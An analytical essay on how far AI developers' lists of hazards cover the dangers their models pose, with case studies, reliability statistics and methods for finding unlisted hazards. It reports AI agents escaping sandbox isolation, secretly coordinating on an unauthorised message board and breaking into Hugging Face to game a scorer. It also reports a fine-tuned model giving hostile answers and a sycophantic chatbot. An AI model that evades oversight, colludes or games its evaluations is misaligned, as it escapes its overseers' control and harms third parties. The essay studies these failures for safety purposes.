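A developer can also compare a new model with an older one already in wide use, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. The developer runs the same benchmarks on both models under the same conditions. If the new model scores consistently lower than one already judged safe without safeguards, the developer concludes that it is safe too. If it does about as well as a model that is safe only because of its safeguards, it needs similar ones.

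The comparison can provide evidence about unlisted hazards because the older model's users have tried it on many tasks that no tester planned. Shah and colleagues think that users, collectively, are likely to discover a capability that the company missed. This seems right for capabilities that many people would stumble on and talk about, but less convincing for one that only a malicious person would look for, since that person would have good reason to keep quiet.

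The argument also assumes that the new model can't do much more than the old one. Google DeepMind calls its version of this assumption approximate continuity. The company expects general ability to improve fairly smoothly as developers increase computing power, data and research effort. Shah and colleagues say that sudden improvements are acceptable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a jump is too large if a model goes from completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably.

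Shah and colleagues found a good deal of evidence for this. In one study they cite, researchers could predict average scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computing power. Scores on individual tasks were often unpredictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which accuracy jumped from chance level to over 90%. They describe two of these, GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task designed to trip up language models. In both, computing power had increased about tenfold or more.

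This makes it unlikely that a model only slightly stronger than its predecessor will suddenly be dangerous in many ways, but it is weaker evidence about a single hazard. The average score over many tasks can rise smoothly while the score on one task jumps, and 20 percentage points is a large error if the model's ability is close to a dangerous threshold. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that models with similar general scores may differ in narrow domains that matter for risk. It adds that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate tests even in a model that seems less capable overall, and that comparisons become less reliable near a threshold.

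Even a familiar model can become more capable when people find better ways to use it. Shah and colleagues warn that its users would then suddenly have access to capabilities that had never been tested for safety.

In an appendix to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which many people inside and outside the company had used. Anthropic judged the differences to be moderate and small enough to rule out dramatic changes in capabilities or reasoning style. It said experience with the older model gave "partial reassurance" about the newer one. It left out some supporting detail to protect its intellectual property, so outsiders can't fully check how similar the models are.

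The reassurance is about whether Opus 4.6 could deceive its testers, whether it would behave differently after release, and whether Anthropic could trust the older models that helped assess it. As evidence, Anthropic says the non-catastrophic problems it saw in released models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to write code that merely passed the tests, had generally shown up before release too. This is useful evidence that Anthropic's pre-release testing finds common problems. But it mostly concerns how models tend to behave and how reliable the testing is, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it rules out unlisted capabilities.

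The pace of progress makes these comparisons harder. Google DeepMind's assumption sets no limit on how fast AI progresses in calendar time, because AI systems that help with research could make the inputs themselves grow very quickly. In August 2025, OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below the High level in cybersecurity, and in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, the level above High. Even if each model in between was a small step from the last, users had only about a year to discover what all of them could do.

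### What a clean record can prove

Engineers have long known that years without an accident don't prove a system is very safe. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a computer system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait over a million years for a failure, and those running 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years.

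AI developers have an advantage here because many copies of a model can run at once. A million copies running day and night would reach ten billion hours in about 14 months. Wide use can therefore reveal quite rare failures, if ordinary users set them off at random. But deliberate misuse depends on whether one of the few people who want to cause a disaster finds a way to do it, and even a large amount of ordinary use, such as homework help, gives almost no evidence about that.

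Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what someone should conclude from a clean record. Suppose a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and that this is all anyone knows about its reliability. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After one year without a failure, there is a 50% chance of a second such year and only a 9% chance of ten more.

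Few people would put the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at 50% on this basis, because they have other reasons to think catastrophes are rare. Littlewood and Strigini argue that most of the confidence has to come from those other reasons. In one of their examples, testers want to show that a system will probably run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand, so they have to start out essentially believing what they hoped to prove. Similarly, developers who cite a clean record as evidence that catastrophe is extremely unlikely are relying mostly on their beliefs about how hard catastrophes are to cause.

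The record also gives little evidence about rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Engineers find and fix frequent faults early, so the remaining faults are the ones a short record is least likely to reveal.

A developer might appeal instead to its record with earlier models. If n products in a row have succeeded, and nobody knows anything else about the developer's methods, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will succeed at

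(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Anthropic's February report lists 19 Claude models. If we count all of them as successes, the formula gives the next model a 20 in 21 chance of success, and so a nearly 5% chance of failure. This shows how little 19 successes can prove by themselves. It isn't a forecast, because people know much more about AI models than the formula assumes.

The formula's estimate is also optimistic, because it treats the next product as if it were like the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that software engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two products were, and asked whether experience with automatic landing systems should count towards confidence in the software that controls a whole aircraft. AI developers mostly judge similarity by benchmark scores, which may not reveal a difference in a narrow domain that turns out to be dangerous.

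## Have the surprises so far come from listed or unlisted hazards?

The surprises so far have come from both listed and unlisted hazards, but the most serious one came from a listed domain. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had been tracking the risk of cyber attack since 2023, but its list didn't describe the way this break-in happened. Several milder surprises weren't on developers' lists at all.

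These cases can be used to test the critics' objection. If unlisted hazards are the ones to fear, then many of the things that go wrong, including the worst, should be missing from the lists. The developers' position implies that unlisted surprises will mostly be mild, because the lists already cover the few abilities that could lead to a catastrophe.

Each case falls into one of three classes:

1. *Listed domain, foreseen route.* The developer named the domain and described roughly how the harm would come about.
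2. *Listed domain, unforeseen route.* The developer named the domain, but the problem arose in a way the developer hadn't described.
3. *Unlisted hazard.* The problem lay outside every domain the developer had named.

Strictly, an unlisted hazard has to be a route to severe harm, and most of the surprises were much milder. The third class here includes the milder ones too, because it would otherwise be almost empty.

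### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

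OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's tests didn't stop the release. OpenAI's checks for severe harm covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. The company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

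The tests OpenAI did have were misleading, because users in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI had also started to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It now thinks this helped weaken the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. So a preference for agreement probably influenced both the training and the trial meant to catch training mistakes. OpenAI adds that several changes that each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

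Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the measurements looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. Its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Sycophancy was therefore a known risk, but it wasn't on the list of problems that could stop a release.

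The harm is hard to estimate because OpenAI mentions mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns but gives no figures. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If all of them had used the new version, a harm that affected one user in a million would have reached 500 people. That is a good reason to test very popular products for mild problems, but such a harm is still far from the catastrophes that safety frameworks address.

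Sycophancy is a propensity, so this case gives little support to the demand for a knowledge inventory.

### Flawed code and hostile answers

A stranger surprise came from an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and received insecure code without any warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of these questions, the model gave malicious advice or said, for example, that AI should enslave humanity. The original model never did this on the same questions.

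When Betley and colleagues altered the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model didn't become hostile, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. One plausible explanation is that the hostile model had learned something general about acting against the user's interests, not just a bad programming habit.

OpenAI's list at the time covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It had no entry for narrow training that makes a model behave worse everywhere. Researchers outside OpenAI discovered this effect, which is not known to have hurt anyone outside the experiment.

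Of the AI cases here, this one best fits the critics' description, because the effect seems to have surprised almost everyone. But the training changed the model's behaviour without giving it any dangerous new ability. A model that is too weak to help with a weapon remains too weak after it turns hostile. The finding matters more for models that have already crossed a capability threshold, because their safety depends partly on how they tend to behave.

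### Persuasion leaves the list and comes back

OpenAI put persuasion on its list of tracked hazards in its first framework in December 2023, alongside cyber attack and weapons, and dropped it from the list on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI said that persuasion risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where media came from. It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, and said it would keep studying how persuasive its models were and looking for misuse.

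The sycophantic version of GPT-4o came out nine days later. Keeping persuasion on the list probably wouldn't have prevented its release, because tests of persuasive ability measure whether a model can change people's minds, and GPT-4o's problem was that it agreed with people too easily.

In 2026 the category returned as "harmful manipulation" in the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through influence operations or election interference. The European Union's code of practice lists the same risk, and OpenAI hadn't announced any change in its view of how severe the harm could be, so the most likely reason for the category's return is that a regulator asked for it.

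Evidence of AI's ability to persuade people has become stronger. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These results make it hard to argue that persuasion can't be measured. They don't settle whether it belongs on a list of catastrophic risks. OpenAI's original objection was about severity, and getting someone to give to charity is far less severe than causing thousands of deaths.

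Persuasion should count as a listed hazard, even though it spent about a year off the main list. OpenAI had named the domain and the obvious route to harm, in which a model gets good at influencing people and somebody uses it to manipulate them. The history shows that a company can document a hazard and later stop tracking it for reasons that have little to do with new evidence about the danger.

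### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on several models, including a research model it didn't intend to release. Each agent had to try to break into practice software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and, in this test, from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some of them got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

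Two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

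The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about OpenAI's automated scorer, not to do damage. Many had received impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They had already found a way to obtain the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had done it. OpenAI later found that the scorer didn't make this check.

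The impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Task for task, the unsolved ones therefore came up

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as often as the others.

#### What OpenAI's list had foreseen

OpenAI had foreseen much of this. In its 2025 framework, it tracked cyber attack as a risk and warned that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act for long periods without direction might bypass its sandbox, the isolated computer in which it runs. The framework also had a Research Category for models that undermine their own safeguards, such as by colluding with the models that oversee them.

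But it had no entry for separate agents that find each other and work together. OpenAI had considered collusion between a model and its overseers, whereas these agents were working on different tasks and weren't supposed to know about one another. OpenAI thinks the behaviour began as a side effect of training other agents to collaborate when they were allowed to.

Wijk and colleagues believe that cooperation let the group reach several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of a good score, because the results would help the others. Testing agents one at a time therefore doesn't establish a limit on what a group like this can do.

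Sharing also undermines the statistics of rare successes. Suppose that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others, and that a developer runs 20,000 agents. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

A rare ability is likely to benefit only a couple of agents if they are truly isolated, but it can quickly become common if the first success opens a channel that others can find. At OpenAI, a single agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others found it within a few hours. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never took part, but over 90% of the 533 active on the board during the attack soon joined in.

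The incident is therefore best classified as a listed domain with an unforeseen route, because nobody reading the framework would have learned that isolated agents might organise themselves into a group of hundreds. A defender of the framework could reasonably call the route foreseen, since the document mentions escape from a sandbox. CSIS sees the incident as a combination of dangerous capability and misalignment, and OpenAI had considered both.

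#### Who noticed, and when

In late May, about seven weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage on an internal service, which the security team repaired. But the people in charge of that response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

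The main intrusion began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, without OpenAI having told it who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

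Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A longer list of hazards would not have fixed that, because the company already had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

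The agents obtained limited private data, took full control of one server and ran their own code on dozens of others. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products. This would have been a serious computer crime if a person had done it, but it didn't come close to a catastrophe, even by the lower thresholds in OpenAI's 2026 framework.

Testing a model before deciding whether to release it protects the public only if the test itself is safe. Here the model caused harm during a test of the same ability that might have made it dangerous after release. OpenAI had reduced safeguards for the test to see what the model could do.

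### Breaches at a company with no cyber threshold

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, the first in April. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

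Anthropic's policy had no separate threshold for cyber attacks at the start of April, and it still had none three revisions later, in the version adopted on 8 July. The nearest entry, on misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, covers only sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. A break-in during a badly configured test falls well short of that.

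Under a strict reading of Anthropic's policy, this hazard was unlisted, but the company already knew about it, since it was testing its models' hacking skills when the breaches happened. Anthropic also states in the policy that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important. At OpenAI, the same incident would have fallen within a listed domain.

So the number of unlisted hazards in the record depends partly on which company has the accident. This case is evidence that a known danger can still cause trouble when developers leave it off the list of thresholds, and that two leading companies made similar mistakes in running the same kind of test. It is weaker evidence that developers overlook dangers.

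### A hazard that biologists had overlooked

None of the AI cases involves an unlisted hazard that could kill millions of people, but biology has an example of one.

Many molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Biologists have studied mirror-image molecules for decades, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, which could be useful in medicine. Some hoped to eventually build an entire mirror cell.

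In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (December 2024), Adamala and 37 colleagues argued that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape much of the immune response in people, animals and plants. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might not be able to attack it either. The group thought it could cause lethal infections on a very large scale. Some of them had previously been working towards building one, which they thought was probably at least a decade away.

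A list of dangers written in early 2024 would probably not have mentioned mirror bacteria. A broad heading such as "novel biological weapons" might have covered them, in which case the domain was listed and only the route was unforeseen. But tests based on known pathogens wouldn't have checked whether a model could help build mirror bacteria. A heading about weapons also doesn't cover well-meaning researchers who make something terrible by accident, which was one of the main ways mirror bacteria could have been created.

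This is the best evidence for the critics' claim that very severe hazards can go unnoticed, even by the specialists most likely to spot them. It is also evidence that people can discover such a hazard by thinking about it, years before anyone could create it. It is less informative about AI models, since no model was involved in the danger or its discovery. People may also have less time to think about hazards from AI, because developers release new models every few months.

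### Sorting the cases

Here are the six cases together:

| Case | On the developer's list at the time? | Who noticed, and how soon | Harm | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025 | No | Some testers had doubts before release; OpenAI recognised the problem within three days | Unknown, mainly to users' wellbeing | Unlisted |
| Hostile answers after training on flawed code, 2025 | No | Outside researchers, in an experiment | None known | Unlisted |
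| Persuasion, 2023–2026 | Yes, except for a gap that began in April 2025 | Researchers, in planned experiments | None in the experiments | Listed, foreseen route |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Cyber attack, yes; cooperation between isolated agents, no | An OpenAI team saw signs seven weeks early; Hugging Face disclosed the break-in after five days | Stolen data and credentials | Listed, unforeseen route |
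| Anthropic's breaches, from April 2026 | No separate threshold | Anthropic disclosed them up to four months later | Three organisations breached | Unlisted, but known |
| Mirror bacteria, December 2024 | Probably not by name | Biologists, at least a decade ahead | None so far | Unforeseen route or unlisted |

Three of the five AI cases were unlisted, which seems to support the critics. The count falls to one, the hostile answers, if it includes only problems that the developer seems not to have thought of. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy, and Anthropic was testing for hacking ability.

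Neither count is strong evidence. Even if the five cases were a random sample of surprises, three out of five would be compatible with a true share of unlisted hazards anywhere between about 15% and 95% (the 95% confidence interval). The sample is also far from random, because the table includes only hazards that somebody, often the company responsible, noticed and made public.

Surprises in listed domains may be overrepresented, because listing a domain leads people to look for trouble there. Both break-ins took place during cybersecurity tests, which developers run often because they take cyber attack seriously. In these cases, the tests also gave the models an opportunity to break in.

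The developers can fairly point out that the two most serious incidents both involved hacking, which OpenAI had considered potentially catastrophic since 2023. Nobody needed an inventory of a model's knowledge to foresee that danger. The surprises that no company had listed were milder, as we would expect if the developers are right. This is partly because companies choose the domains they consider gravest, but it also suggests that they haven't chosen badly so far.

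The critics can reply that knowing the domain wasn't enough to prevent either incident. OpenAI had a threshold for cyber attack and a warning about sandboxes, but it didn't anticipate how its agents would behave together. Betley and colleagues' result was also a surprise about behaviour, and GPT-4o's sycophancy was partly one too. If routes and behaviours keep surprising the people who write the lists, a model's low score on a test for a foreseen route is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

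Both readings fit the record because the lists have been a fairly good guide to where serious trouble would arise but a poor guide to how it would arise. None of the AI cases was a catastrophe, so the record can't show whether the lists would be as good a guide to where one would arise. A single severe disaster by a route outside every company's list would be strong evidence against the developers' position, while another few years of mild surprises would be only weak evidence for it.

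## How can hazards that nobody has listed be found and guarded against?

Developers can look for unlisted hazards by testing models without a fixed list of dangers and by watching how people use the models. They can also limit the damage from hazards they miss. This approach is a middle position between a full inventory of a model's knowledge and a fixed list of dangerous domains. It doesn't require developers to know everything a model has learned, but it treats the list of domains as incomplete and open to revision.

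Searching for unlisted hazards is worthwhile, and some of it takes little effort. But no one can yet establish that a search has found every hazard that matters, so guarding against the missed ones is at least as important.

### Testers without a list

A red team usually has an assignment, such as getting a model to help with a nerve agent. Open-ended red teaming, as defined in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), doesn't restrict testers to risk categories chosen beforehand. The framework was written for SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. It recommends that developers use both their own staff and outsiders for this work, during training and before release.

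Their example of what such a team might find is a long context, which lets a model take in a great deal of text at once. Suppose a developer assumes that a model can help with biological weapons only with what it learned in training. If users can give the model hundreds of papers to read, that assumption is wrong, as the experiments with filtered training data also suggested. Biology was already on the list, but the developer now has to revise its threat model and reassess the risk.

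Campos and colleagues require testers to have a systematic method, relevant expertise, and enough time, money and access to the model. They also require the developer to promise not to interfere with or suppress what outside testers find. Possible hazards then go through several rounds of review, each more thorough than the last. An early round might use a fishbone diagram, which sorts the possible causes of an event into categories. A hazard that still looks severe gets a full threat model.

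They also reverse the usual burden of proof for hazards already in the research literature. A developer may leave one out only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the developer has to record its reasons. Under this rule, OpenAI couldn't have dropped persuasion merely because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm.

Expertise is the hardest condition to meet. Specialists thinking about their own field recognised the danger of mirror bacteria, and a developer worried about biology can hire biologists, but it can't tell which specialists it needs for a hazard that nobody expects. The best available answer is probably a varied team that is free to follow up anything odd.

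The developer must also be willing to act on vague findings, as OpenAI failed to do when some of its testers had doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### Few companies have promised to search

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on identifying unknown risks, where 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the criterion and 10% means that it barely acknowledges it.

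Amazon and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve companies described a process for finding hazards outside its existing categories. They scored almost as low on using red-team results to revise their threat models, and again none scored above 10%.

The companies did better on other criteria, though not well. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, but none of the companies had a good practice for unknown risks.

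These grades measure written commitments, not what companies do. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave the company no credit because they couldn't tell whether the practice had continued. They also graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI was grading companies against its own standard, since the criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and some people worked on both papers.

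So companies with low scores may still be looking for unlisted hazards. But outsiders can't hold a company to a search it never promised, and a company that is late with a release can easily cut that search short.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's rules go further than the companies' own policies. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers them a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation.

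Companies must also look for other risks by listing those that could come from the model, studying the nature and sources of each, and deciding which are systemic. They must consider incidents, near misses, what they learn from monitoring released models, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office, as well as their own ideas.

The code's first appendix, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, starts the search with five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Companies must also draw on a list of examples that includes major accidents, critical infrastructure, public mental health, the environment and concentration of power. A company whose chatbot had extensive knowledge of faulty railway signals would therefore have to consider the risk of a crash, even though railways aren't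 among the four named risks.

The appendix also lists possible sources of risk, including 14 capabilities and 10 propensities, and states that the list is not exhaustive. One of the propensities is "colluding" with other AI systems. The code came out in July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Its entry on collusion is broader than the one in OpenAI's framework, so it might have led someone to think about groups of agents, though not necessarily to predict what happened.

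A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. For the four named risks, a company must set measurable levels of danger. For other risks, it may use different criteria if measurable levels aren't suitable. A hazard can therefore stay on the list without a good test. OpenAI's criteria for Tracked Categories don't allow this.

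The weakest part is the testing. The European Commission's code requires open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, but it puts them in the stage where companies analyse risks they have already identified. Testers studying cyber attacks, for example, must watch for surprises, but the requirement does not clearly oblige them to run the kind of test Campos and colleagues want, which starts with no particular risk in mind.

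The code gives outsiders a better chance of finding what the company missed. After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning where available. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These duties don't apply if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.

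The code itself also needs updating. In a statement published with it, the experts who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years (a long time in this field), and emergency updates in rare cases. They complained that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development, and asked for a foresight unit to do it.

### Machines that look for surprises

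People can try only so many things, so researchers have built systems that use one model to explore another. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the first model the scientist and the second the subject. The two can be copies of the same model. The process repeats these steps:

1. The scientist looks at a random selection of the tasks found so far.
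2. It invents a new kind of task and writes the instructions and a way of scoring the answers.
3. It compares the task with the most similar existing ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. The subject attempts the task several times, and the system records a capability if it succeeds consistently or a failure if it consistently fails.

When GPT-4o was used in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, at about ten cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. Some results would have been hard to guess. For example, GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

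Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though the scoring was slightly too generous and was less reliable on tasks that people rated very difficult. This lower reliability is a serious weakness for safety work, because dangerous new abilities are likely to involve difficult tasks.

After all 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new, so the search was far from finished. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the subject, the system found 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Some were in areas that GPT-4o hadn't explored as the scientist, such as inventing languages for imaginary species, so GPT-4o evidently had abilities that its own proposals had missed. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several scientists, and they recommend the method as a supplement to existing safety tests.

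The experiments used short text exchanges and models that are now old. None of the findings Lu and colleagues highlight was a route to severe harm, and the scientist wasn't looking specifically for one. A better scientist could presumably do more, but someone would still have to read thousands of results and notice the one that matters.

Another approach is to study how people already use a model. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for doing this. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and the model then writes a description of each group. Analysts can browse the groups without deciding in advance what to look for and without reading private conversations. In one case, Anthropic found a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each conversation looked harmless on its own, so the network could be detected only from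 the pattern across them.

To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups that contain too few people, which makes it good at finding misuse by many accounts but poor at finding one person with an unusual plan. Sampling makes the problem worse, because a sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a type of misuse that occurs in one conversation in ten million.

### Estimating what is still unseen

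Even an unfinished search contains some information about what it has missed. If testers keep seeing things for the first time, there is probably a lot left to see. The Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians developed for problems such as counting unseen species, makes this precise. Suppose testers examine N transcripts, sort them by the kind of behaviour they show, and find that n₁ kinds appear exactly once. Then

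chance that the next transcript shows a new kind ≈ n₁ ÷ N.

If 120 kinds of behaviour appear exactly once in 10,000 transcripts, about 1.2% of further transcripts will show a kind that wasn't in the first 10,000.

This works because the next transcript should be about as likely to show a new behaviour as a transcript chosen at random from the 10,000 is to show one found in none of the others, provided it comes from the same source. A behaviour is found in none of the others only if it appeared exactly once. That is true of 120 of the 10,000 transcripts, so the chance is about 1.2%.

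Estimating *how many* new kinds would turn up in a much larger sample is harder. Let n₂ be the number of kinds seen twice, n₃ the number seen three times, and so on. For a further sample t times as large as the first, the classical estimate is

new kinds ≈ t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

When t is 100, the formula multiplies n₃ by a million, so a tiny chance variation in the data can change the answer enormously. Statisticians therefore use a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms. With a typical setting, the multiplier for n₃ falls to about 52. This makes the estimate much more stable but introduces some bias.

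Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the smoothed version to nine language models, in a method they call KnowSum. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, checked the answers against reference works, and estimated how many more theorems would appear with 100 times as many answers. Here are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
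|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total because more of the theorems it named were rare. Li and colleagues ran similar tests on diseases, document searches and open-ended questions, and say that the models typically expressed only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. In the theorem test, however, seven of the nine models named more than half of their estimated total.

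They checked the method by hiding part of their data and predicting what it contained. The predictions were accurate when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the visible part. The totals in the table depend on extending the estimate to 100 times as many answers, which this check didn't cover.

The method estimates what a model would eventually produce under one way of asking, which may be far less than what it knows. Its estimate of the number of theorems known by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading commercial model in early 2025, was only a sixth of its estimate for Mistral 7B, a small open model. It seems very unlikely that Claude knew so many fewer theorems. More likely, it kept naming the same famous ones when it got the same question. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions, or settings that made the answers more varied, raised the estimates.

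This limits what a Good–Turing estimate can contribute to a safety case. If the 10,000 transcripts come from ordinary users, the 1.2% applies only to more ordinary use. A harmful behaviour that appears in one ordinary transcript in ten million adds almost nothing to the 1.2%, yet an attacker who asks the right questions might produce it one time in ten. Testers could use a red team's transcripts instead, which would make the estimate more relevant, but only to attackers who think like that team.

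The estimate also does not measure severity. The unseen 1.2% might all be harmless, such as new styles of poetry, or a small part of it might be catastrophic. The size of the estimate depends on how the testers define a kind of behaviour. If they count bad advice about each drug as a separate kind, instead of counting all bad medical advice as one, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise.

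The estimate is most useful for deciding whether to keep looking. A red team that still finds a new kind of hazard in one of every ten sessions shouldn't stop, but a low rate of discovery doesn't mean that what remains is safe.

### Guarding against what the search misses

Nuclear regulators have a name for the possibility that a safety analysis has left something out. They call it *completeness uncertainty*. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, then estimate how often each would happen and how bad it would be. If sequence i has frequency fᵢ and consequence cᵢ, then

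total risk = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009) distinguishes three reasons the total might be wrong. Engineers may have used the wrong values (parameter uncertainty), represented part of the plant badly (model uncertainty), or left a term out of the sum.

A draft of the NRC guidance gives two examples of what might be missing: unrecognised phenomena, and known factors that have no agreed method of analysis. The first corresponds to an unlisted hazard, and the second is close to OpenAI's position on manipulation.

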